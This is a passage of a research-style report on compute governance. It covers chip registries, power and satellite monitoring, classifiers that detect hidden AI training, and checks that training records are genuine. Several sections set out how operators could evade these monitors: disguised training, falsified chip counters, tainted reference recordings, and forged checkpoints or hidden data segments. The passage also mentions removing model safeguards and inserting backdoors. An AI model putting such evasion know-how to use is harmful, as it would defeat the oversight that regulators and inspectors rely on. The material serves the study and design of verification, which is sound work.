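They accept frequent false alarms, reasoning that few companies can afford frontier training. That may underestimate the work for inspectors. If the speed limit were set so that 10²⁶ FLOP would take three years, about 1,070 H100s running at peak speed would reach it. Epoch AI estimates that there are more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, enough for some 14,000 clusters of that size, and many of them presumably serve ordinary products.

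A provider that watched only for the legal threshold would get far fewer alarms, but it would miss a lot of training. Fennimore's second cluster could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days whatever the company trained on it. Seferis and Fist note that removing safeguards from a published model can take little compute. A provider therefore has to look at the customer, the hardware and the pattern of use as well as total compute.

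### Chips outside the cloud

For chips that developers own, the closest equivalent to a cloud provider's account records would be a chip registry, a list of who holds each chip and where. The November 2026 rule creates a small part of one. Suppliers don't need the new country licence to send advanced chips to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but they have to give the bureau monthly reports with detailed product information. Registering new chips is fairly practical because so few companies make them. But millions of older chips are already in use, and some have passed through resellers, so a registry that began today would have large gaps.

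Data on power use can help fill gaps in other records. Heim and colleagues describe an EU rule that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and incoming and outgoing data traffic. The rule has an environmental purpose, but its threshold is low enough, equivalent to about 400 H100s, that the reports should cover any site capable of frontier training. The reports cannot show whether a site's equipment is AI chips or ordinary servers.

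Satellite images can reveal a large data centre while it is still under construction. Cooling equipment and electrical substations give a rough idea of its capacity, and infrared sensors can detect its heat once it is running. Satellite monitoring works best for large, separate buildings. Fennimore's 4,000 chips would draw about 5 megawatts, and if they shared a data centre with other tenants, a satellite image would show nothing unusual. The landlord's contracts would be better evidence. Satellites are most useful for finding places to inspect. An inspector who gets inside can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a registry and see how they are connected.

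The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans, has drafted a treaty that would combine all these methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, because the tamper-resistant devices that could replace the inspectors still need development.

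### Small clusters and distributed training

The treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would draw roughly 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out on a satellite image or in a city's electricity use. A single cluster of this size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the danger to the treaty comes from many small clusters working together over the internet.

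The draft already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one small cluster might have had no way to prove that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that extrapolates results from published experiments to much larger networks, and concludes that the limit on computing power left a loophole. MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Large models need a lot of memory, and some chips have much more of it for their speed than an H100. The added limit reduces the number of such chips that an unregistered site can hold.

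In the simulations, the change nearly doubled the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and multiplied the number of sites it needed by five. The extra cost might not stop a government or a rich company, but secrecy would be harder to maintain. Technicians would have to set up and repair tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the network. MIRI considers such a network highly unlikely to stay hidden.

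That conclusion depends on extrapolating beyond anything researchers have tried, and on the coalition having first found a very large percentage of existing chips. No such search has taken place. MIRI's full analysis, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), accepts that recent advances could let developers train frontier-scale models without a large data centre, which many proposals for monitoring compute assume they can't do.

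### Effects on individuals

Current thresholds hardly affect individuals. One H100 in typical use would take about eight years to reach 10²³ FLOP, the EU's usual minimum for a general-purpose model, and about 800 years to reach 10²⁵. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists this as an advantage of using compute, because compute is proportional to its cost, so the rules fall mainly on the best-funded developers. But a small company with 16 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in six months and might then have to document its model under EU law.

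Lower thresholds would cover many more people. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and 100 H100s could train it in under ten months. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models how the same trend lowers costs and gives more actors a reason to acquire a capability that only frontier developers once had. A regulator who wanted to keep control of that capability would eventually have to supervise university groups and small firms.

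MIRI's draft treaty sets its hardware limit high enough that ordinary people would not exceed it by accident. But the owner of a single H100 could reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a training run needs approval, in about 290 days, and a group with 16 could do so in 18 days. Neither would have to register the hardware, so the authorities would depend largely on the owners to come forward. The treaty would also restrict some research on AI algorithms and enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers, so it could affect people who own no AI chips.

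Identity checks could affect individuals much sooner. The customer-identification rule proposed in 2024 covered small cloud customers as well as people who rented large clusters. CDT, a digital-rights group, objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that Americans would have to prove their status to use a cloud service. Providers would have to keep foreign users' contact details, payment information and access times for long periods and hand them to the government on demand. CDT also argued that the required reports on AI training would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which prohibits providers from disclosing some of this information without a subpoena or other legal process.

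It is also unclear how much the checks would achieve. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that hackers might steal the identity documents that providers collected, while attackers would continue to work through intermediaries. This criticism applies most to checks on every small account, since a customer who needs thousands of connected chips has far fewer places to get them. Even for large customers, though, providers would bear most of the cost of vetting, and Tan reports concerns that vetting could lead foreign data centres to buy Chinese chips instead.

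Governments could also misuse what they learn. American law already lets intelligence agencies collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan mentions being able to observe Chinese AI companies this way as a possible reason to keep them as customers. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that providers can restrict or shut off access at any stage. That makes cloud controls flexible, but a government could use the same power against a critic or a favoured company's competitor. In the United States, a provider that monitored customers only because the government told it to might count as a government agent, and the constitutional limits on searches could then apply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and might leak sensitive information, but they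 consider the current race to build superintelligence more dangerous.

Most of the proposed safeguards limit which customers are checked and what data providers share. Heim and colleagues would check only customers with access to frontier-scale hardware. Regulators could ask for general usage figures, but providers would keep detailed records unless an investigation or court case required them. CDT wanted providers to collect less data and keep it for less time. It also asked the department to drop compulsory disclosure or limit it to companies the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover.

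Replacing customers' names with codes, as Seferis and Fist suggest, protects privacy less than it seems to. The codes have to match across providers so that a training run split between them can be detected, and someone has to be able to link the codes to real customers before an inspection. Restricting checks to large clusters protects individuals better, but that restriction will be harder to defend if distributed training improves or dangerous models come to need much less compute, because small clusters would then matter too.

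## Telling training from other work by power draw and telemetry

A regulator who has found a cluster and knows who rents it still has to find out what the chips are being used for. Workload classification is an attempt to infer this from signals such as power draw. Seferis and Fist's method for detecting split training runs depends on such classification, because each cloud provider would have to recognise training on its own machines without reading the customer's data. Three studies from June, September and November 2026 tested how well workload classification works.

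### The rhythm of a training run

Training repeats a cycle, about once a second in many large runs. In the forward pass, the chips compute the model's predictions for a batch of data, and in the backward pass they calculate how to change each weight. A large run divides each batch among many chips, which then have to exchange their results. Finally, the optimizer update changes the weights. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and needs little arithmetic.

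During training, power draw rises while the chips compute and falls while they wait for each other. Computing usually takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together because they all wait for the same data exchange. In most large buildings, by contrast, fluctuations in the power draw of separate machines cancel out.

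Inference needs only the forward pass. The chips first process the user's prompt in a burst of heavy arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time, at a pace that depends mainly on memory speed. Requests arrive irregularly, so the power draw usually has no steady rhythm.

### From a signal to a label

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into categories. To build one, researchers record chips doing known jobs and cut the recordings into short windows. For each window they calculate features, such as the average power, how much it varied and how regularly it rose and fell. The June and September studies both use a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and votes for a label. One forest separates AI work from everything else, and a second separates training from inference.

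The features have to include changes over time. In the June study, researchers ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. Processing long prompts was one of the closest matches.

### Reading the chip's own counters

The June study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used telemetry, the measurements that a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second. This does not slow the chip down or expose the model or its data. They collected 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200.

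The classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on each type of chip after leaving that type out of its training data. Accuracy stayed above 99% for every type, probably because the classifier had trained on many of the same jobs run on other chips.

They then ran five rounds of disguising training and retraining the classifier to detect it, which produced 20 families of disguise. The classifier detected every disguise it had trained on. For families left out of its training data, its detection rate averaged 92.2% but fell to 42.6% for the hardest one, which the researchers had designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. When disguised training ran on several chips at once, the detection rate was at least 99.6%. That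 is encouraging for large runs, although the biggest machine in the study had eight chips.

### Measuring the power cable from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. An auditor could own such a probe and read it without the operator's software. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings at about ten million measurements a second. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip.

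When tested on language models left out of its training data, the classifier put 97% of the recordings in the right category (training, inference or non-AI). Always guessing the largest category would have scored 55%. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. The sampling rate mattered little, since the classifier still scored 95% when it used only one in every 256 measurements.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They trained a classifier on three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the other 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the language model. Adding a rule to detect the optimizer update raised the lower rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, a large slowdown to accept for even a partial chance of escaping detection.

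The inference recordings are limited to prompt processing and include no token generation. Prompt processing is the harder of the two to distinguish from training, but a chatbot does both. When the November study applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to its own recordings, one flagged all of the prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but missed one form of hidden training entirely. The two sets of recordings differed in equipment and model size, so these results do not refute the 97% accuracy, but a verifier could not assume the same accuracy in another data centre.

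### Recognising declared work instead of training

Both classifiers need examples of training, and both did worst on disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a model only to recordings of work the operator had declared, which here meant prompt processing, token generation and idling. The model scores each five-second window by how much it differs from these recordings. A separate set of recordings of declared work determines the threshold, and the two sets together form the reference. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

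Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, hidden within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate and may have an innocent explanation.

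Much of the work in this method also goes into building the reference, which has to include everything the operator may legitimately run. When Kimpson left out prompt processing, the monitor flagged all of it. The recordings also have to span several days, because with a reference from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same token generation on other days. A cloud company that serves hundreds of models would need a far larger reference than Kimpson's, and nobody has tested how well the method would work with one.

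### What each method has to trust

| Study | Signal | Fitted to | Result | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on the chip | Labelled training and other work | 98.2% of windows correct | The chip's readings and the software that passes them on |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables | Labelled training and other work | 97% of recordings correct | The probe, and that its examples resemble the operator's work |
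| Kimpson | Current in the power cables | Declared work only | 188 of 188 episodes detected | The probe, and that the reference is complete and honest |

An operator who controls a machine's software can falsify its counters, for example by sending old readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari's result therefore depends on three protections: a way of reading the counters that the operator can't alter, a signed channel to the verifier, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. The problem is most serious when a developer owns its chips, and smaller when a cloud provider monitors a customer, since the customer does not control the host machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals, such as delays in a chip's responses, that remain useful when neither the host nor the chip is trustworthy, but presents them as a complement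 to other evidence.

An outside probe avoids the problem of false counter readings, but it requires access to the building, protection against tampering and probably staff on site. It may also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from a chip exposed a model's design, its weights and even users' text. A company would have good reason to refuse a very fast probe, so the finding that slower measurement works almost as well could matter in practice.

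The weak point of Kimpson's method is the reference recording, which the verifier makes on the operator's own chips. Some mistakes in the recording are obvious, such as leaving out idling, which put the monitor in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can accept training as normal, miss it later and raise no alarm on declared work. A small amount of training in the recordings that set the threshold was enough to hide one run completely.

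An honest mistake can do the same. When the recordings used to set the threshold included idling but those used to fit the model did not, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. A verifier can look for such failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test exposed the mistake with idling, but it did not reveal when the operator had trained during the threshold recordings, because the monitor still flagged ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The verifier therefore has to control how the reference is made as well as test the finished monitor.

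### From one chip to ten thousand

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds manageable for one chip. If the same rate held for each of 10,000 separately monitored chips, the result would be:

10,000 chips × 1 alarm ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

Across 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to deal with an alarm about every three seconds. However, this estimate rests on a single alarm in 8.8 hours, so the true rate could be very different. If alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, that observation is compatible with anything from about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour across the 10,000 chips.

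That alarm also came during 8.35 hours of idling. The test day included less than half an hour of declared inference. The monitor raised no alarm in that time, but Kimpson calculates that the true alarm rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour for each chip. This figure matters more because a busy data centre would spend much of its time on inference. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce 63,000 alarms an hour, which would make the monitor useless.

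The June classifier has a similar problem. In an hour, 10,000 chips produce 1.2 million separate 30-second windows. If none of them contained training, about 37,000 would be wrongly flagged at a false-positive rate of 3.06%. A verifier could raise the threshold or ignore isolated flags, but would then miss more of the short or well-disguised training.

Pooling the signals is more promising, because a large training run affects many chips at once and continues for days. Suppose a verifier divides the 10,000 chips into groups of 100 and investigates only when alarms start on at least five chips in a group within the same minute. At Kimpson's rate, a group would average 0.19 false alarms a minute. If these alarms were independent, five or more would coincide in one of the 100 groups about once every four days. A hidden run using all the chips in a group should trigger far more than five alarms.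 A run on four chips would go unnoticed, but that is acceptable if the aim is to find large-scale training.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that errors are independent across chips. If the operator starts a legitimate new service that is missing from the reference, every chip running it could trigger a false alarm at the same time. Pooling would not prevent this, because it removes random errors but not errors that all the chips share.

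A single meter for a whole data centre would measure the combined power draw of its machines. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the regular rhythm of training. They used a method from sonar that can follow a rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. With at least two measurements a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in a five-minute window, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

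A day has 288 such windows, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows and raised an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for a data centre doing declared work. This method produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, close to their target of 0.1%. Under the most effective disguise they found, it caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93% more compute to train a model equally well.

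These results come from simulated power data, and the researchers had to devise the model of inference themselves. The training side has better support, since *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes real recordings in which power dips as the chips synchronise. But other work, such as inference on a large batch of stored questions, can also draw power in a regular rhythm, so a verifier would need to learn what normal operation looks like at each site.

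Equipment that protects the grid can also make training harder to detect. EasyRider is a power supply designed to smooth out the power swings of training, so that when power inside the rack drops by 80%, the draw from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. A meter at the building's grid connection might then miss the swings, and the verifier would have to put one closer to the chips.

### What a label leaves open

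An inspector can learn from a correct label that a chip was training, but not which model it trained, on what data or for what purpose. Fine-tuning a model to summarise medical notes uses the same training cycle as fine-tuning it to remove its safeguards. The label also does not prove that a model changed, since Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a run that performed the training computations but discarded each update.

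Power draw also gives a poor estimate of how much computation took place, since the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power recording could fail to rule out. In the worst case on A100 chips, this was 116% of the most the machine could compute in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a format in which the chip runs faster. It fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work and measure its energy use.

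To learn which model a chip trained, an inspector would need other evidence, such as the company's workload logs. Network taps, which record the data passing between machines, could show which chips worked together.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

Even a perfect classifier would have trouble measuring reinforcement learning, because the chips spend so much of the time generating answers. In the main reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), for example, a typical step for the smaller of two models took 462 seconds, and generation took up 81% of that time.

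The second cluster at the invented company Fennimore AI spent 8.6 million GPU-hours on reinforcement learning. If 81% of that time went to generating answers, a classifier that labelled every window correctly would count only about 1.6 million GPU-hours as training. An inspector who added up the labels would conclude that the cluster had mostly served users.

Detecting that some training took place is easier than measuring how much. At the smaller model's pace, each chip that takes part in both stages performs an update about every eight minutes, and a monitor may need to detect only one of these updates. But a developer can generate answers on one group of chips and update the weights on another. The first group never performs a backward pass, and its power draw may look much like that of a chatbot service. *CTRL* (2026) instead describes a system that runs both activities on the same chips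 at the same time, so their signals overlap.

Generating answers for training leaves some chips idle while the longest answers finish. It also requires the system to produce each token's probability in a form that matches the training computation, as Gholipour and colleagues note. It is unclear whether a power probe could detect these differences from ordinary inference. None of the three studies lists an ordinary reinforcement-learning run among its recordings.

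*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike. It also questions whether the distinction will remain a good basis for rules as models gain more from extra compute per answer, since even an accurate classifier would label that compute as inference.

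## Checking that a model was trained as declared

To learn which model a chip trained and on what data, a verifier needs the developer's own record of the run. The developer could have falsified that record, so the verifier has to test it against evidence that is hard to fake.

### Linking chips to a training record

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs, either at home or under a treaty. It is a design with several unsolved problems, and it works in four steps:

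1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. Large models don't fit on one chip, so the copy contains only a slice of the weights. The firmware also computes a hash of the slice, a short code that changes if any of the numbers change. This hash is the fingerprint, and the firmware keeps it on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
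2. The developer keeps a detailed record of every training run.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a registry of who owns each chip. The inspector checks their serial numbers, reads the fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering. This can happen in the data centre or at a neutral site.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the matching slice of weights and a training record that leads to it. The verifier tests that record, then checks whether the run followed the rules.

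The copies have to be taken at random times, or the developer could swap in false weights just before each one. The developer also needs records of small runs, since a slice of weights doesn't show how large a run it came from.

Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its firmware. Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards, and they need to catch only one tampered chip from each large run. Older chips are a bigger problem, because many lack the necessary security features. Chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for firmware to tell this work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer let the verifier monitor. The power classifiers developed since then might help check what the exempt chips were doing.

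### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction *f* of a developer's chips took part in a hidden run. A randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − *f* of not being one of them. If an inspector picks *n* chips, the probability that none of them took part is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips took part and the inspector wants a 95% chance of finding one, 0.99ⁿ has to be at most 0.05:

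*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 chips

The required sample size depends on the fraction of chips involved and hardly at all on the total number. For example, an invented company, Fennimore AI, has 10,000 declared chips and another 4,000 in a subsidiary's hidden cluster. If the registry links both clusters to Fennimore, 29% of its chips took part in the hidden run, and nine samples are enough. If nobody has linked the subsidiary to Fennimore, an inspector would need about 11,200 samples from a world stock of 15 million H100s. If the 4,000 chips are missing from the registry, sampling will not find them.

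The most important assumption is that a sampled chip still holds evidence of the run. If only a fraction *q* of the participating chips hold it, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ. In Shavit's example, a chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. After a 30-day run, 95% of the chips would hold at least one fingerprint, and the inspector would need 314 samples instead of 299. After a three-day run, only 26% would, and the inspector would need 1,155.

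However, finishing quickly does not help the developer avoid detection. Completing the same run in three days would take ten times as many chips, so 115 samples would be enough. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips never lowers the chance of detection.

The formula also assumes that the developer cannot influence which chips the inspector picks, and that the verifier will recognise a false record when the developer produces one. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

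| Size of run | Developer with 1,000 chips | With 100,000 chips | With 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures assume H100s running at peak speed. Real training is slower, so it needs more chips or time and is easier to detect. But the guarantee covers only runs at least twice the permitted limit, because a fingerprint from the first half could have come from a run that stopped before exceeding the limit.

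For a worldwide system, Shavit considered 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among them would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The inspections therefore seem feasible, but they are useful only if the verifier can test the records.

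### Rerunning part of a training run

A training record contains the code, the settings (including the random seed, a number that determines every random choice), the data in the order they were used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Continuing training from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state, the running averages that the software uses to adjust the weights.

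Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of it. Their main aim was to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with a list of the training examples used in between and hashes of those examples. The verifier then does the following:

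1. Test whether the initial weights look random. If training began from an existing model, ask for that model's record too.
2. Find the segments between checkpoints in which the weights changed most.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each of these segments and train on the listed examples.
4. Compare the result with the next checkpoint and accept the segment if the difference is within a set tolerance.

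Jia and colleagues check the largest changes in the weights because honest training usually changes them in small steps, while a forger who joins up invented checkpoints is likely to need a large jump somewhere.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the compute needed to rerun each segment but takes more storage. Suppose Fennimore's declared run produced a model with a trillion parameters, and each checkpoint takes ten bytes per parameter, including the optimizer state. A thousand checkpoints would fill 10 petabytes. Rerunning one of the thousand segments would take 21,600 GPU-hours, or about two hours on all 10,000 of Fennimore's chips.

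*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found cheap ways to forge these early proofs. Audits are also harder than ownership disputes, because a developer under audit has the true training record, which a thief claiming a stolen model lacks. The developer might also spend twice the cost of training on a forgery to hide a forbidden run, while the thief has little reason to spend more than training would cost.

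### Making a false record harder to construct

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed their checks for a developer that might forge its training record. Some known forgeries started from supposedly random weights that were secretly close to the finished model. Others used data made to push the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent both, the developer must compute the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed then determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the initial weights and the order, so a forger cannot tailor the data to the initial weights.

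A verifier can test every segment of the training record with little compute. A language model temporarily predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable text it has never seen. If the record is true, this advantage should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that text. To check this, the verifier runs the saved checkpoints on a small sample of the data, without any new training.

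Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. They then simulated several kinds of false record:

- When they joined the records of two different runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
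- When they invented checkpoints by averaging the weights of two real ones, the usual jump in memory was missing.
- When they left out part of the declared data, a test on 1% of the data could distinguish even small omissions from honest training.
- When they secretly added data to one segment, the memory test found nothing, since a verifier can't test a model on text it doesn't know about. But the weights changed unusually far in that segment, and rerunning it exposed the difference. This worked when the addition was 50% more of the same kind of text or only 5% of computer code.

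The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as training, not counting any segments that the verifier reruns, so they are practical for routine use. However, they can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which may be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The verifier also needs the training data, code and weights, which developers would be reluctant to hand over. Choi and Shavit both suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

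### Choosing segments at random

If a verifier always reruns the training segments with the largest changes, a forger knows which ones to make convincing. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the verifier instead picks segments at random, after the developer has published a hash of its checkpoints. This hash is a cryptographic commitment, which lets others check later whether anyone has altered the record.

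The calculation is the same as for sampling chips. If a share *s* of the segments is invented and the verifier reruns *k* of them, the forged record passes with a probability of at most (1 − *s*)ᵏ. If a tenth of the segments are invented, rerunning ten segments leaves at most a 35% chance that the record passes, and rerunning 29 leaves less than 5%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three types of small network with up to about 500,000 parameters, rerunning ten segments each time. When 10% of the record was invented, 31% to 49% of the forgeries passed, depending on the network. At 30% invented, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50% none did. The 49% rate was mostly due to chance. In 21 of the 22 forgeries that passed for that network, the ten segments drawn for rerunning included no invented ones.

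Researchers also tried to detect forged training records from statistics that the developer reported about each training step. The detectors did little better than chance because forgeries that copied genuine statistics looked almost the same as honest records, so the verifier has to repeat some of the computation.

Checking 29 of the 1,000 segments in Fennimore's declared run would take about 626,000 GPU-hours, or 2.9% of the original compute. A verifier with 1,000 H100s would need 26 days. In the experiments, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because the verifier first trained its own reference model, partly to decide how much difference to accept. Nobody is likely to do that for a frontier model, so the verifier would need another way to set this tolerance.

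Rerunning random segments works well for catching large-scale fabrication but is unlikely to find a single change. If Fennimore tampered with one segment in a run of 1,000, rerunning 29 randomly chosen segments would have a 2.9% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require rerunning 950.

To save storage, Nguyen and colleagues let the developer commit one pass through the data at a time and then delete the checkpoints that the verifier did not draw. But if the verifier draws a fixed number in total and the developer can tell when the last draw has happened, the developer can invent the later segments without being checked. Giving every segment the same independent chance of selection would avoid this. The verifier also has to check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. Otherwise, a developer could present a genuine record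 of one run with the model from another.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Two training runs with different random seeds end with different weights, even if the models are equally good. Runs with the same seed, data and code can also end with different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the rounded result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

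A verifier who can't reproduce a training segment exactly must allow some error, and a forger can exploit that allowance. For one type of network, Nguyen and colleagues had to accept errors of up to 84% of the distance that the weights moved in a segment. One segment passed even though the forger had skipped the last 15 of 50 steps.

The simplest remedy is for both sides to use the same equipment. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for checking inference, reports that Nvidia chips such as the H100 can produce identical results when the chip model and software versions match. The system therefore requires operators and verifiers to use the same chip model. *Hawkeye* (2026) partly removes this restriction by imitating the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In tests on several chip designs and number formats, it exactly reproduced every multiplication of 4,096 × 4,096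 matrices. Matrix multiplication is the central operation in training, but an exact replay also has to reproduce the other operations and the way thousands of chips combine their results.

The company Gensyn has done this for a complete pretraining run. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues report training a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about 28 days. They fixed the order of the data, of the sums inside each chip and of the exchanges between chips. They also published hashes for every training step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat any of the 80,957 steps on one machine, even one with a different kind of processor, and should get exactly the same result. The auditor doesn't have to allow for small numerical differences, so even one altered training example should show up if the auditor repeats the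 step that used it.

Training on the full cluster was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, and computing the hashes reduced the speed by a further 22%. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept this for a run that already takes months, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the slowdown from hashing.

A single H100 running at the cluster's speed per chip would also need roughly 20 minutes to check one step and about three years to check the whole run. Gensyn wants many independent auditors to share the steps. The auditors would have to trust Gensyn's software for reproducible arithmetic or examine it themselves.

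### What a verified record proves

If Fennimore's record passes these tests, a verifier can be fairly confident that the declared data, code and settings produced the final weights. The verifier can then calculate the training FLOP from the model's design and the number of tokens, without guessing how efficiently the chips ran. A hash of the final weights also lets a safety tester confirm that the company supplied the same version of the model for testing.

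The record doesn't establish how the model will behave. Someone can know every document in a dataset without knowing what a model will learn from it, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they claim that their audit lets people know with certainty which biases a model may have. A backdoor could even come from declared data, if nobody noticed the few documents that caused it. The verifier still has to test the model, which it can do on the same isolated cluster that reran the segments.

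Shavit combines the record with random chip inspections to find undeclared runs. Suppose an inspector samples a chip from Fennimore's second cluster and finds a fingerprint of the unannounced model. Fennimore would then have to produce a record of the model's reinforcement learning, which is harder to check than ordinary training. The model generates its own training data during the run, so the developer cannot fix the dataset and its order in advance. Choi and colleagues' protection against forged data therefore does not apply.

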